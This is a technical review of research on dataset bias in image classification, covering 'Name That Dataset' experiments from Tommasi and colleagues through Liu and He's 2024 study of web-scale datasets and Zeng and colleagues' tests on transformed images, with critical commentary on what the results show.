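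They first repeated "Name That Dataset" with the same kind of classifier and as many images per dataset as in 2011. The network features made the sources much easier to tell apart. Datasets made in a laboratory were easy to recognise with any descriptor, and the improvement was clearest on PASCAL, SUN and two others. ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Bing, a set of images from web searches, were still the hardest to distinguish, but the classifier confused them less than before. This report calls such a setup a linear probe on a frozen encoder. Nobody had trained the network to recognise datasets, but its features still contained the information that identifies them.

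The twelve datasets contain different kinds of object, which could explain part of this result. Tommasi and colleagues ran a second version with only ImageNet, Caltech-256, Bing and SUN, restricted to 40 kinds of object that all four contain, with equal numbers of each. The network features again did better. Caltech-256 pictures tend to have white backgrounds and standard poses, and with the network features the classifier correctly assigned many that it had placed in ImageNet when using visual words. Restricting the 40 kinds of object removes differences in the choice of objects, but not in how the pictures present them or how the datasets' makers stored the pictures.

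Tommasi and colleagues also tested whether the better features made object recognition more portable, by training a classifier on those 40 objects in Caltech-256. With visual words, it was right on 25% of other Caltech-256 images and an average of 12% across ImageNet and SUN. With network features, the figures were 73% and 38%. Accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets tripled, so network features were still the better choice for recognising as many objects as possible, but the gap grew from 13 to 35 percentage points. As a share of accuracy on Caltech-256, the loss shrank slightly, from 52% to 48%. Tommasi and colleagues preferred a measure based on the difference in points, and by that measure the bias had increased.

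How well network features transferred between datasets depended on the object. A car classifier trained on ETH80, a dataset of toys, had an average precision on MSRCORID's real cars of about 25% using visual words and 91% using network features. A cow classifier trained on ETH80 using network features reached 90% on ETH80 itself but no more than 8% on any of the three other datasets.

Unfamiliar negatives also mattered more here than in most of the 2011 results. A cow classifier trained on MSRCORID averaged 21% on other datasets. When Tommasi and colleagues tested it on the other datasets' cows but took the negatives (pictures without cows) from MSRCORID, the average rose to 57%. The classifier could recognise many of the unfamiliar cows, but it also mistook unfamiliar things for cows. The same change hardly helped the classifier trained on ETH80.

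They then tried the method of Khosla and colleagues on the network features. It usually did worse than an ordinary classifier trained on all the images together, although with visual words it usually did better, as it had in 2012. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that the more detailed features emphasise the differences between datasets and leave less information in common for the shared weights to capture. A simpler technique did help. They trained a classifier on Bing images, used it to label images from the new dataset, and added the images it labelled most confidently to its training data.

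### A test set rebuilt by the original recipe

These datasets all had different makers and methods. A harder case is a dataset deliberately built to match another. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small images, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran existing classifiers on the old and new images.

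Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new ImageNet test set, often called ImageNetV2. The ranking of models stayed almost the same, and each point of improvement on the old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the drop had come from years of tuning models to the old test set, recent models should have lost the most accuracy and the ranking should have changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder and the models did not generalise even to this small change.

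Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that much of the drop came from how the replication matched the two sets. To make the images comparable, Recht and colleagues had asked several people whether each image showed its supposed object. They then chose new images so that their selection frequencies, the share of people who said yes to each image, matched those of the old ones. With only a few answers per image, this share is a noisy estimate of how recognisable the image is.

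For example, suppose that an image is either clear, so that 90% of all people would recognise the object, or unclear, so that 60% would. In the old dataset 80% of images are clear, but among the new candidates only 40% are. We show each image to ten people and keep the images that exactly eight of them recognise. This happens for 19% of clear images and 12% of unclear ones. Clear images therefore make up 86% of those kept from the old dataset, but only 52% of those kept from the new candidates. Both groups have a measured frequency of 80%, but the new images are harder to recognise, with a true average of 75% compared with 86% for the old ones.

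After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The new images are still harder for the models, but most of the difference seems to come from noise in the selection, and much less from an unknown change in the kind of picture.

A drop in accuracy also puts a lower limit on how well the best dataset classifier could do. By the bound given earlier, a drop of 11.7 points means that the total variation distance between the two labelled test sets is at least 0.117. The best classifier that sees both an image and its label could then name the source with at least (1 + 0.117)/2 ≈ 56% accuracy, and could do far better if the sets also differed in compression or image size.

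### Expectations for larger datasets

By 2023 there was reason to expect larger and less curated collections to be harder to tell apart. Torralba and Efros had recommended starting from a large unlabelled collection, and the newer datasets in their tests had generalised better than most older ones. Model and Shamir found the weakest signatures in pictures gathered from many sources. Two large collections from the web were among the sources that Tommasi and colleagues found hardest to separate. Liu and He returned to the question in 2024 and described the newer datasets as "hopefully less biased".

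The evidence for this was thin. In 2014 Tommasi and colleagues observed that more and larger datasets had not led directly to better generalisation. ImageNet also had its own biases. Many of its pictures contain people even when the label is something else, and a classifier trained on Caltech-256 often labelled ImageNet's umbrellas and laptops as "people". The confusion between ImageNet, Caltech-256 and Bing was also weak evidence that they were similar, because it decreased as soon as researchers used better features.

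## The 2024 revisit: modern networks on web-scale datasets

Liu and He tested this expectation by playing "Name That Dataset" with six very large image collections. Neural networks had meanwhile become far better at finding patterns in images, which should have made the game easier.

The 2024 study used large, general pre-training datasets. In pre-training, a network learns from a broad collection of images before anyone trains it for a particular task. The study excluded benchmarks, which tend to have their own peculiarities, and datasets devoted to one subject, such as city streets or flowers.

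### How researchers collected the six datasets

YFCC consists of pictures from Flickr, a photo-sharing website. Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, gathered 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos uploaded between 2004 and 2014 under Creative Commons licences, which allow reuse. They excluded only items that users had marked as "screenshot" or "other", and gave preference to photos with a recorded location. Of the 25 most common cameras in the dataset, 22 are digital single-lens reflex models, the kind that keen photographers buy, and three are iPhones. Thomee and colleagues found almost the same mix of subjects, cameras, dates and countries in a random sample of 100 million public Flickr items. YFCC is therefore close to a representative sample of Flickr, though not necessarily of photos from other sources.

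CC is short for Conceptual 12M, a set of 12.4 million web images with their alt-text, the description a web page supplies for people who cannot see the picture. Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptual 12M*, kept only JPEG files larger than 400 pixels whose longer side was at most 2.5 times the shorter one. They also ran a program that names the things in a picture, and used the overlap between those names and the alt-text to decide which pairs to keep.

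LAION and DataComp both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Liu and He used a 2-billion-image subset of the full LAION-5B collection. To build that collection, *LAION-5B* (2022) took images with alt-text and dropped those with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. It then scored each pair with CLIP, a model that produces similar embeddings for an image and a text that match, and removed pairs with low scores.

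Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (*DataComp*, 2023) started from about 88 billion image addresses in Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. After removing unsafe material and near-copies of images in their test sets, they drew a random pool of 12.8 billion and blurred the faces in it. DataComp-1B, the version used in this experiment, contains the 1.4 billion image-text pairs that passed a combination of their two best filters. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) identifies filtering by CLIP score as a key step in building both DataComp-1B and LAION.

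WIT contains 11.5 million images from Wikipedia in 108 languages. To build it, Srinivasan, Raman and colleagues (2021) required each image to be at least 100 pixels high and wide. They removed maps, tiny icons and placeholders, and kept only a small share of the images that recur on many pages, such as flags and logos. The sixth dataset, ImageNet, has 14 million images from search engines.

These procedures could leave both semantic differences and low-level signatures. For example, Flickr users upload holiday photographs, while Wikipedia editors add pictures to illustrate articles. CC contains only JPEG files, but WIT also includes PNG files, which are compressed differently. Liu and He note the differences in source and filtering, but were still surprised by how well a network could use them. They do not discuss DataComp's blurred faces, which would be an easy cue if their copy of the dataset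 contained them.

### A million images from each dataset

Liu and He drew 1 million training images and 10,000 validation images at random from each dataset and ignored the captions. Their standard model was ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network from 2022 with 27 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

To speed up loading, they shrank larger images so that the shorter side was 500 pixels, and report that this had little effect on accuracy. Before testing, they scaled every image to a shorter side of 256 pixels and cropped the central 224 × 224 pixels. They argue that the network therefore cannot directly use an image's original size or proportions as a cue. Saleknia and Sabokrou objected in 2026 that it may still do so indirectly, because resizing can leave traces of the original size.

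Each three-way score is measured on 30,000 validation images, so random sampling of those images gives it a standard deviation of only about 0.2 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain differences of several points between the experiments below.

### Accuracy for every combination of three datasets

Liu and He trained a classifier on each of the 20 ways to choose three datasets out of six. Chance level is 33.3% throughout.

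| Datasets | Accuracy | Datasets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC, CC, ImageNet | 92.7% | YFCC, CC, DataComp (YCD) | 84.7% |
| YFCC, LAION, ImageNet | 91.9% | CC, WIT, LAION | 84.3% |
| CC, WIT, ImageNet | 91.3% | CC, LAION, ImageNet | 84.1% |
| WIT, LAION, ImageNet | 90.7% | YFCC, CC, WIT | 83.9% |
| YFCC, DataComp, ImageNet | 90.2% | CC, DataComp, WIT | 83.6% |
| DataComp, WIT, ImageNet | 88.9% | CC, DataComp, ImageNet | 82.8% |
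| YFCC, WIT, ImageNet | 86.7% | YFCC, DataComp, LAION | 72.1% |
| YFCC, WIT, LAION | 86.6% | DataComp, WIT, LAION | 71.5% |
| YFCC, DataComp, WIT | 85.8% | DataComp, LAION, ImageNet | 68.2% |
| YFCC, CC, LAION | 85.0% | CC, DataComp, LAION | 62.8% |

Only four combinations fall below 80%, and each contains both DataComp and LAION. The confusion matrix for all six datasets also shows that the network often mixed up these two. Liu and He attribute this to the datasets' shared source, Common Crawl, and their similar use of CLIP.

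Even so, the network could tell DataComp and LAION apart to some extent. If the two had the same distribution, a classifier could only guess between them, and its accuracy on those two plus any third dataset could not exceed 66.7%. The network scored 72.1% when the third dataset was YFCC. The best possible three-way accuracy is at most (2 + TV)/3, where TV is the total variation distance between DataComp and LAION. A score of 72.1% therefore implies a TV of at least 3 × 0.721 − 2 ≈ 0.16, so the best two-way classifier would be right at least 58% of the time. With CC in place of YFCC, accuracy was below 66.7%, so the network must also have confused some CC images with the other two datasets.

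Accuracy was 79.1% with four datasets (YFCC, CC, DataComp and WIT). It fell to 67.4% when Liu and He added LAION, then rose to 69.2% when they added ImageNet, even though chance level fell from 20% to 16.7%. ImageNet is probably easier to recognise than the average of the other five.

The type of network made little difference. On YCD, AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, scored 77.8%. VGG-16 reached 83.5%, ResNet-50 83.8% and ViT-S, a vision transformer, 82.4%. Slides by Zeng and colleagues, who later studied which visual information reveals the source, give 82% for a modern network on YCD. ConvNeXt-T has several features that AlexNet and VGG-16 lack, but none of them is necessary for the task.

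Network size also mattered surprisingly little. A version of ConvNeXt with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%, and larger versions brought diminishing gains. Such a small network has little capacity to store the appearance of many kinds of object, so much of the accuracy probably comes from regularities that are easy to compute. These could be low-level signatures or visible properties of the picture, such as a white background.

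### ImageNet and its copy

Liu and He also trained a classifier to tell ImageNet's validation set from ImageNetV2, the test set that Recht and colleagues built by following the original procedure. The images look very alike, and the classifier had only 8,000 training images from each set. It was still right 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The drop in object-recognition accuracy between the two sets had implied a total variation distance of at least 0.117. The new result raises that lower bound to 2 × 0.818 − 1 ≈ 0.64, so the two sets differ much more than that drop had shown. The difference could come from how people selected the pictures or how the files were later processed, and Liu and He report no test that would distinguish between these explanations.

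### Twenty researchers play the game

To find out how hard the task is for people, Liu and He asked 20 volunteers to classify 100 YCD images each, one at a time. All were researchers with a background in machine learning, and 14 had worked in computer vision. They could browse as many labelled training images as they liked while answering, with no time limit.

The average score was 45.4% and the median 44%. Eleven people scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and two above 50%. With 100 images per person, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about five points, so these scores give little evidence that some people were better than others. Together, though, the 2,000 answers were clearly more accurate than the 33.3% expected from guessing. The vision researchers did no better on average than the rest.

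The participants named these cues, with the number of people in brackets where it was more than one:

| Dataset | Cues named more than once | Examples of cues named once |
|---|---|---|
| YFCC | people (6), scenery (3), lifestyle (2), high resolution (2) | natural lighting, plants, sport, weddings, clutter |
| CC | cartoons (2) | logos, furniture, animals, explanatory text, low resolution, bright images |
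| DataComp | white background (3), single items (2), products (2), text (2), animated pictures (2) | advertisements, stickers, screenshots, close-ups, retro style |

Many of these cues overlap between datasets. Participants associated cartoons, products, logos and text with both CC and DataComp. Liu and He accept that a white background can help but consider the presence of people meaningless, because all three datasets contain pictures of people. However, a cue that occurs in every dataset is still useful if it is more common in one.

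The network may have scored 84.7% against the human average of 45.4% partly because it learned from far more examples, so the gap does not show that people cannot see the signatures. When Liu and He trained the same kind of network on 10,000 images per dataset without augmentation, it scored 43.2%, slightly below the human average. A person who studied a million images from each collection might also do better, although people's lifetime of experience of what pictures show was of limited help.

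Before they knew the result, nine of the vision researchers guessed how well a neural network would do. Two said 60%, six said 80% and one said 90%, so most of them expected it to beat people easily.

### Memorisation or general patterns

Liu and He also checked whether the classifier had memorised its training images or learned patterns that apply to new ones. They varied the number of training images and the amount of augmentation, which alters images at random so that the network rarely receives the same input twice. Random cropping uses a different part of the image each time. RandAugment applies changes such as rotation or a shift in contrast. MixUp blends two images, CutMix pastes a piece of one into another, and both mix the labels to match.

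| Augmentation | 10,000 images per dataset | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 71.9% | 76.8% |
| Random cropping | 66.1% | 74.5% | 84.2% |
| Cropping and RandAugment | 70.2% | 78.0% | 85.0% |
| Cropping, RandAugment, MixUp and CutMix | 72.4% | 80.1% | 84.7% |

Every model trained for the same number of steps, equivalent to about 300 passes through ImageNet's 1.28 million images. The network processed each image nearly 13,000 times with 10,000 images per dataset, and about 130 times with a million. More images and stronger augmentation both make memorisation harder, yet accuracy on new images rose with almost every increase in either. The exception was the last increase in augmentation with a million images per dataset, where accuracy fell by 0.3 points.

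For comparison, Liu and He trained the network to tell apart the three random sets described earlier, which they drew from a single collection, YFCC, and call "pseudo-datasets". With 100 or 1,000 images in each set, the network learned every training label. With 10,000, it did so only without augmentation, and with 100,000, training failed with or without it. The network's accuracy on new images stayed at chance level.

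This contrast is good evidence that the real datasets contain regularities that extend to new images. Liu and He also describe the patterns behind the improvement as "semantic", but the contrast does not establish this. Traces of compression can generalise to new images just as well as a preference for landscapes. If someone saved one of the pseudo-datasets at a lower JPEG quality, a network could learn to recognise it from that alone, including in new images from the same set. More training data would also help the network detect faint traces. The original pseudo-datasets lack such a cue because they all come from YFCC and share its file handling.

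Some of the regularities may also come from parts of a dataset rather than the whole. According to Thomee and colleagues, a single photographer, Andy Nystrom, contributed about 200,000 pictures to YFCC. A random draw would put about 2,000 of them in the training set and 20 in the validation set, so a network could classify those 20 correctly by recognising his camera or neighbourhood. Those 20 pictures hardly affect the score, but other photographers' pictures will also appear in both sets. Liu and He describe a random split of the images, with no separation by photographer or website.

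### What the networks' features contain

A network may encode an image's source without being trained to do so. Liu and He tested this with a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by reconstructing images that have been mostly hidden. This is called self-supervised learning because the training targets come from the images themselves rather than from labels. Liu and He then froze the trained encoder and fitted a linear probe to its output.

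The probe reached 76.2% on YCD when the MAE was trained on ImageNet, which contributes no images to the YCD task, and 78.4% when the MAE was trained on YCD images without their dataset labels. The same type of network trained directly to identify the source dataset scored 82.9%. A general-purpose encoder thus contains most of the information needed for the task, as Tommasi and colleagues had found with older networks and smaller datasets. However, an MAE is trained to predict pixels, so its features may represent sharpness and fine texture as well as objects.

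Liu and He then tested whether networks trained to identify an image's source dataset had learned anything useful for recognising objects. They froze these networks and trained a linear probe to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 object classes, where random guessing would be 0.1% accurate.

| Training of the frozen encoder | Accuracy on ImageNet objects |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 6.7% |
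| Naming the source: YCD | 27.7% |
| Naming the source: YCD and WIT | 34.2% |
| Naming the source: YCD, WIT and LAION | 34.2% |
| Naming the source: all six datasets | 34.8% |
| MAE | 68.0% |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7% |

Learning to identify an image's source dataset gave much better features than random weights, but much worse ones than methods designed to produce general features, such as the self-supervised MoCo v3. Adding WIT to the training data improved the features considerably, while adding LAION made no difference. The six-dataset network had also trained on ImageNet images, but only with the dataset's name as their label.

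Liu and He take these results as evidence that the dataset bias is related to the content of the pictures. The network probably did learn something about content, but a probe can only show that information is present in the features, not that the network relied on it to identify the source. Detectors for edges, colours and textures would help with object recognition even if the network had learned them to recognise a style of processing. A useful comparison would be a network trained to detect only a file property, such as JPEG quality. If its features did almost as well on ImageNet objects, the 27.7% would be weak evidence that the bias is related to content.

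### Colour changes, noise, blur and smaller images

Liu and He tested the low-level explanation by corrupting the images, using one type of corruption at a time. They applied each corruption to both the training and validation sets and trained a new YCD classifier, so the network could adapt to the altered images.

| Corruption | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | |
| Colour jitter, strength 1.0 | 81.1% | −3.6 |
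| Colour jitter, strength 2.0 | 80.2% | −4.5 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 77.3% | −7.4 |
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.3 | 75.1% | −9.6 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 3 | 80.9% | −3.8 |
| Gaussian blur, radius 5 | 78.1% | −6.6 |
| Reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% | −6.3 |
| Reduced to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% | −16.3 |

Liu and He consider that datasets may carry different traces of JPEG compression or colour processing. They expect the corruptions to disrupt such traces effectively, so if the network depended on them, its accuracy should fall close to 33.3%. Since accuracy stayed between 68.4% and 81.1%, they conclude that the network must use something more.

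The weak point is the assumption that the corruptions remove all low-level signatures, when each removes only some. Colour jitter randomly changes properties such as brightness and saturation, but a sharp image stays sharp. Blur removes fine detail but preserves the overall colour balance. Noise hides faint patterns in a single image, but a network trained on a million noisy images may still learn a pattern they share.

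Suppose one dataset's images are slightly sharper and warmer in tone than the others' because of the software that processed them. Colour jitter would disrupt the tone but leave the sharpness, and blur would do the opposite. A network could pass both tests by using the remaining cue, without using anything the pictures show. If a network still succeeds after a corruption, that rules out only explanations that rely entirely on cues the corruption destroys. Liu and He report no test that combines several corruptions.

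The reduction to 32 × 32 pixels is the most informative of these tests because it removes almost all fine detail. Coarse layout and colour are still enough for 68.4% accuracy, about twice chance level, and accuracy rises to 78.4% at 64 × 64 pixels. Compression artifacts that exist only in fine detail therefore cannot explain the whole result. But coarse colour can reflect a camera's settings or later processing as well as the subject, so even these small images do not isolate content.

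The losses also don't measure how much the original network relied on low-level signatures. Shrinking a picture also makes small objects and text unrecognisable, so some of the 16.3-point loss may come from lost content. The losses can also understate that reliance, because the network trained on small images had to use whatever remained. A network trained on intact images might rely mainly on compression traces if those were easier to learn, even though it could have reached 78.4% without them.

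Liu and He write in the text that the models go beyond low-level biases, and in the results caption that "low-level signature is not a main responsible factor". Their results support the first claim if by low-level biases they mean fine compression artifacts. To support the second, they would have had to measure which cues the original 84.7% classifier used.

### Training on one web-scale dataset and testing on another

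Torralba and Efros showed in 2011 that object recognition got worse when a model was tested on a different dataset from the one it was trained on. Liu and He could not repeat that test directly because their six datasets do not share a set of labels. As a substitute, they used MoCo v3, which trains a network to match two randomly altered versions of the same image among versions of many other images. The loss is lower when the network matches them more confidently and correctly.

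The table shows the loss on validation images from each dataset. Each column stands for one set of training data, and lower numbers are better.

| Tested on | Trained on YFCC | Trained on CC | Trained on DataComp | Trained on WIT | Trained on LAION | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 1.761 | 1.971 | 2.216 | 1.969 | 2.332 | 1.941 | 1.940 |
| CC | 2.202 | 1.759 | 1.891 | 2.059 | 1.902 | 2.077 | 1.841 |
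| DataComp | 2.668 | 1.885 | 1.772 | 2.238 | 1.787 | 2.040 | 1.822 |
| WIT | 2.083 | 2.012 | 2.161 | 1.742 | 2.236 | 2.157 | 1.915 |
| LAION | 2.764 | 1.874 | 1.801 | 2.288 | 1.779 | 2.233 | 1.847 |
| ImageNet | 2.026 | 1.970 | 2.023 | 2.004 | 2.097 | 1.742 | 1.860 |
| Average | 2.251 | 1.912 | 1.977 | 2.050 | 2.022 | 2.032 | 1.871 |

On every dataset, the model trained on that dataset had the lowest loss. The increase in loss from training on a different dataset varied widely. On LAION images, the DataComp model's loss was almost as low as the LAION model's (1.801 against 1.779), while the YFCC model's was 2.764. CC, DataComp and LAION, the datasets the classifier separated least accurately, were also good substitutes for one another.

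The combined training set took a sixth of its images from each dataset, so it was no larger than the others. It gave the lowest average loss, 1.871, ahead of CC at 1.912. Liu and He suggest that mixing datasets may be a simple way to reduce dataset bias. But the comparison favours the mixture, because the mixture contains images from every dataset in the test. Testing whether mixing helps with unfamiliar images would require leaving the test dataset out of the mixture, as Khosla and colleagues did in 2012.

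With MAE instead of MoCo v3, the pattern was similar but the differences were much smaller. On YFCC images, for example, the YFCC model had a loss of 0.419 and the others between 0.422 and 0.429. The model trained on the combined set again had the lowest average loss, 0.376, compared with 0.378 to 0.383 for models trained on single datasets. On DataComp images, the models trained on DataComp, LAION and the combined set all had a loss of 0.306.

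These losses show that differences between datasets still affect what a network learns, but they do not measure how much those differences matter in an application. A gap of 0.1 in matching loss does not correspond to a fixed change in how many objects a network recognises. The losses also do not separate the effects of image content from those of file handling, since both could make unfamiliar images harder to match or reconstruct.

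### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirmed that networks can recognise an image's source across very different kinds of collection. In 2026 Saleknia and Sabokrou tested three types of network on the YCD task, then on a five-way task that added LAION and WIT. YFCC was the easiest to identify in both. DataComp was the hardest in the YCD task. In the five-way task, accuracy was lower on both DataComp and LAION, in line with the confusion that Liu and He had reported.

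Medical images gave even clearer results. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports near-perfect recognition of four chest X-ray datasets, where guessing would give 25%. Chest X-rays all show the same part of the body, which limits differences in subject, but scanners, processing and printed text can vary between hospitals. When collections differ visibly, a linear classifier can be enough. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a linear classifier using CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings was 97.3% accurate at separating two pools of images that differed in resolution, framing and photographic style.

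*Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) applied the same idea to generated images, testing whether networks could tell which of four image generators had produced a picture. Chance was 25%. ResNet-50 was right 100.00% of the time, and a convolutional network with only two layers reached 98.81%. Linear probes on frozen DINOv2 and CLIP encoders were well above chance but confused the generators more often. Since a two-layer network can recognise little of what a picture shows, the generators probably leave simple traces in the pixels. This conclusion does not apply directly to YCD, because a generator computes every pixel, while a web dataset mixes files from many cameras and programs.

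## Which visual information reveals the source: tests on transformed images

Liu and He's corruptions each damaged one aspect of an image and left the rest, so they could not show which information a network needs. In December 2024, Zeng and colleagues, including Liu, instead converted every image into a form that keeps only one kind of information, such as object outlines or a written description, and trained a new classifier on the result. If the classifier can still identify the source, the remaining information is enough for the task.

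The tests used the YCD task (YFCC, CC and DataComp) with the same network as Liu and He, ConvNeXt-T, and the same number of images. The network was trained for only 23% as long, so it scored 82.0% on unaltered images instead of Liu and He's 84.7%. This 82.0% is the baseline for all the results below, and chance level is 33.3%.

| Version of the image | What it keeps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 82.0% |
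| Autoencoder reconstruction | The picture, with some fine detail lost | 77.4% |
| Segmentation map | The kind of thing at each point | 69.8% |
| Long caption | A paragraph of description | 66.1% |
| Short caption | A sentence of description | 63.8% |
| Labelled boxes | The name, position and size of each object | 61.9% |
| Object contours | The outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Depth map | The relative distance of each point | 73.1% |
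| Edge map | Sharp changes in brightness | 71.0% |
| Shuffled 16-pixel patches | Small pieces of the picture, out of place | 80–81% |
| Shuffled pixels, same order for all images | The mix of colours and a trace of position | 58.5% |
| Shuffled pixels, new order for each image | The mix of colours | 52.2% |
| Mean colour | One colour per image | 48.5% |
| High frequencies | Fine detail, in grey | 79.2% |
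| Low frequencies | Coarse layout, in grey | 70.4% |

These scores do not come from memorised training images. When Zeng and colleagues repeated Liu and He's pseudo-dataset test with boxes and edge maps, accuracy on new images again stayed at chance level. The scores also depend little on which networks draw the boxes, contours and depth maps, since switching to much smaller ones changed accuracy by less than a percentage point.

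### What can leak through each transformation

A segmentation map colours each pixel by the kind of thing it belongs to, such as wall, building or sky. The network that made the maps has 150 classes. The bounding boxes come from a detector with 1,203 classes, but they leave out the sky, the walls and the shapes of objects. The class names also appeared as small printed words inside the picture, which the classifier had to read, and this may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

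LLaVA 1.5, a model that can describe images, wrote a one-sentence caption and a one-paragraph caption for each picture. A text model then learned to name the source from the captions alone. Blur, compression or original size could help this classifier only by changing the captioner's choice of words. For example, a captioner may write "a blurry photo" or mention fewer objects when the picture is too small to show them clearly. Subtler effects are also possible because captioners rely on visual encoders. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, found that JPEG compression and camera model influence which images such an encoder represents as similar.

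Even so, captions can convey few such traces, and they are the study's best evidence that the three datasets differ in what they show. To measure how much the traces affect the captions, one could caption the same pictures at two sizes and test whether a classifier can tell the two sets of captions apart. Content may also reveal more than the 66.1% result suggests, because even a long caption leaves out most of a picture.

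The autoencoder result is harder to interpret. A variational autoencoder encodes an image as a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The one used here, from the image generator Stable Diffusion, reduces 196,608 numbers to 12,288. Zeng and colleagues expected it to suppress traces of compression and resolution while keeping the content. Because accuracy fell by only 4.6 points, they suggest that low-level differences may matter less than semantic ones. But an autoencoder is designed to return an image that looks the same, so the rebuilt image keeps properties such as softness and colour balance, which could still reveal the source.

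Edge maps, contours and depth maps contain no colour or surface texture, yet each gave higher accuracy than segmentation maps, boxes or captions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that object shapes and spatial layout differ considerably between the datasets. A silhouette often shows what the object is, so this result is not evidence of a difference separate from content. On their project page, they describe shape and geometry as semantic bias in its "most rudimentary forms".

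These maps may also reveal how sharp or how large the original file was. A blurred photograph has fewer sharp edges. Size could affect the thickness of the lines, because the team made the maps before rescaling the images, from files whose shorter side was at most 500 pixels. If a program draws an outline one pixel wide, the line becomes about 2.6 pixels wide when an image with a shorter side of 100 pixels is enlarged to 256, and about half a pixel wide when one with a shorter side of 500 pixels is reduced to 256. A network could use this difference regardless of what the lines outline.

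The 500-pixel limit would not have made images from different datasets the same size, since it only shrinks large images. Stored image size can clearly distinguish one dataset from another. *i1* (2026), a paper on training an image generator with public data, reports that none of the 98,121,424 images in its copy of YFCC had a shorter side of at least 512 pixels, compared with 98% of those in Megalith, another set of real images. Other copies of YFCC may differ, but this one shows that a whole collection can share a size limit unrelated to what its images depict.

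When the team shuffled patches of 16 pixels, accuracy was about 80% when each image had its own random order and 81% when all images had the same order, so the network hardly needs the overall layout of a scene. Like Erukude's shuffled tiles, these patches preserve both texture and traces of processing, so the test cannot separate the effect of content from that of file handling.

ConvNeXt-T reached 52.2% accuracy when each image's pixels were shuffled in a new random order, and 58.5% when all images were shuffled in the same order. With a fixed order, each position in the shuffled image always comes from the same place in the original, so the network can still learn, for example, that a certain spot is often bright. The lower figure partly reflects a weakness of ConvNeXt-T on this task, since ResNet-34 scored 60.8% when the order changed for each image.

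Reducing each image to its mean colour leaves only three numbers, yet accuracy was still 15 percentage points above chance. YFCC images are darker on average than those in CC and DataComp. The classifier often confused CC and DataComp images, which have similar colours. White backgrounds would make product pictures brighter, but so would a different exposure or later editing.

In greyscale versions of the images, a low-pass frequency filter kept coarse patterns, which repeat up to 40 times across the image, and a high-pass filter kept finer ones. Networks identified the source dataset more accurately from the fine patterns (79.2%) than from the coarse ones (70.4%). Fine patterns include hair, foliage and print as well as marks left by file handling.

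A further test suggests that file handling explains at least part of this. Zeng and colleagues found that accuracy was higher with a high-pass cutoff of 150 than with one of 115. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a cutoff of 150 leaves only the finest diagonal patterns, which can show little of any object. They suggest that a cutoff of 115 also lets in less distinctive frequencies, which obscure the more distinctive ones.

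### Why the percentages are not shares of the bias

The scores in the table do not divide the bias into separate shares, such as one for colour and one for shape. Zeng and colleagues gave a classifier two versions of each image at once and measured its accuracy. The third column shows what the accuracy would have been if the two versions' margins above chance added together.

| Versions combined | Accuracy of each alone | Accuracy if the margins added up | Measured accuracy |
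|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pixels and boxes | 52.2%, 61.5% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| Shuffled pixels and contours | 52.2%, 73.1% | 92.0% | 74.2% |
| Boxes and contours | 61.5%, 73.1% | 101.3% | 73.1% |

Adding boxes to contours did not improve accuracy, probably because the contours already show most of what the boxes reveal about the source. A picture of a single mug on a white background can be recognised as a likely DataComp image from its box, contour, caption or mean colour, so the same image counts towards the accuracy of all four tests.

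The 4.6 points lost after the autoencoder also don't measure the share of accuracy due to low-level signatures, because a retrained classifier can replace lost cues with others, as with Liu and He's corruptions. The scores also depend on how much information each transformation discards. Contours give higher accuracy than labelled boxes, but a contour map contains much more information than a few rectangles, so the result does not show that shape matters more than the identity of objects.

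The scores also don't show what the original classifier, which had 82.0% accuracy, relied on. To investigate this, Zeng and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influenced a network's answer. In their examples, it highlighted a herd of elephants, a table and chair, and a pen. However, these are only a few images, and a region can influence the answer through its sharpness or texture as well as through the object in it.

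They also sorted the images by object class and calculated the largest share that any one dataset had in each class. The classifier tended to be more accurate on classes that came mostly from one dataset. This may be because it used the objects, or because the most lopsided classes belong mainly to YFCC, the easiest of the three datasets to recognise. Accuracy on those classes would be high even if the network ignored the objects.

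### What the pictures in each dataset show

Zeng and colleagues compared the content of the YCD images using recognition models trained on three other labelled datasets. YFCC images contained the most kinds of object, followed by CC and then DataComp. Image size could explain part of this gap, since a recognition model will miss small objects in a small image.

They then reduced each image to a list recording whether each kind of object was present, and trained a logistic regression to predict the source from that list. This simple model gives each kind of object a weight for each dataset and adds up the weights of the objects present. It was right about 52% of the time. Traffic lights, clock towers, telephone poles and buildings were among the strongest signs of YFCC. Dolls, rings, vases, blazers and websites were signs of CC or DataComp.

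An even simpler rule did almost as well. A recognition model assigns one ImageNet label to the picture, and the guess is the dataset in which that label is most common. This was right 50.4% of the time, so a picture's subject reveals something about its source even without information on how the picture presents it. Both figures are well below the 61.9% for labelled boxes, which also show the position, size and number of objects.

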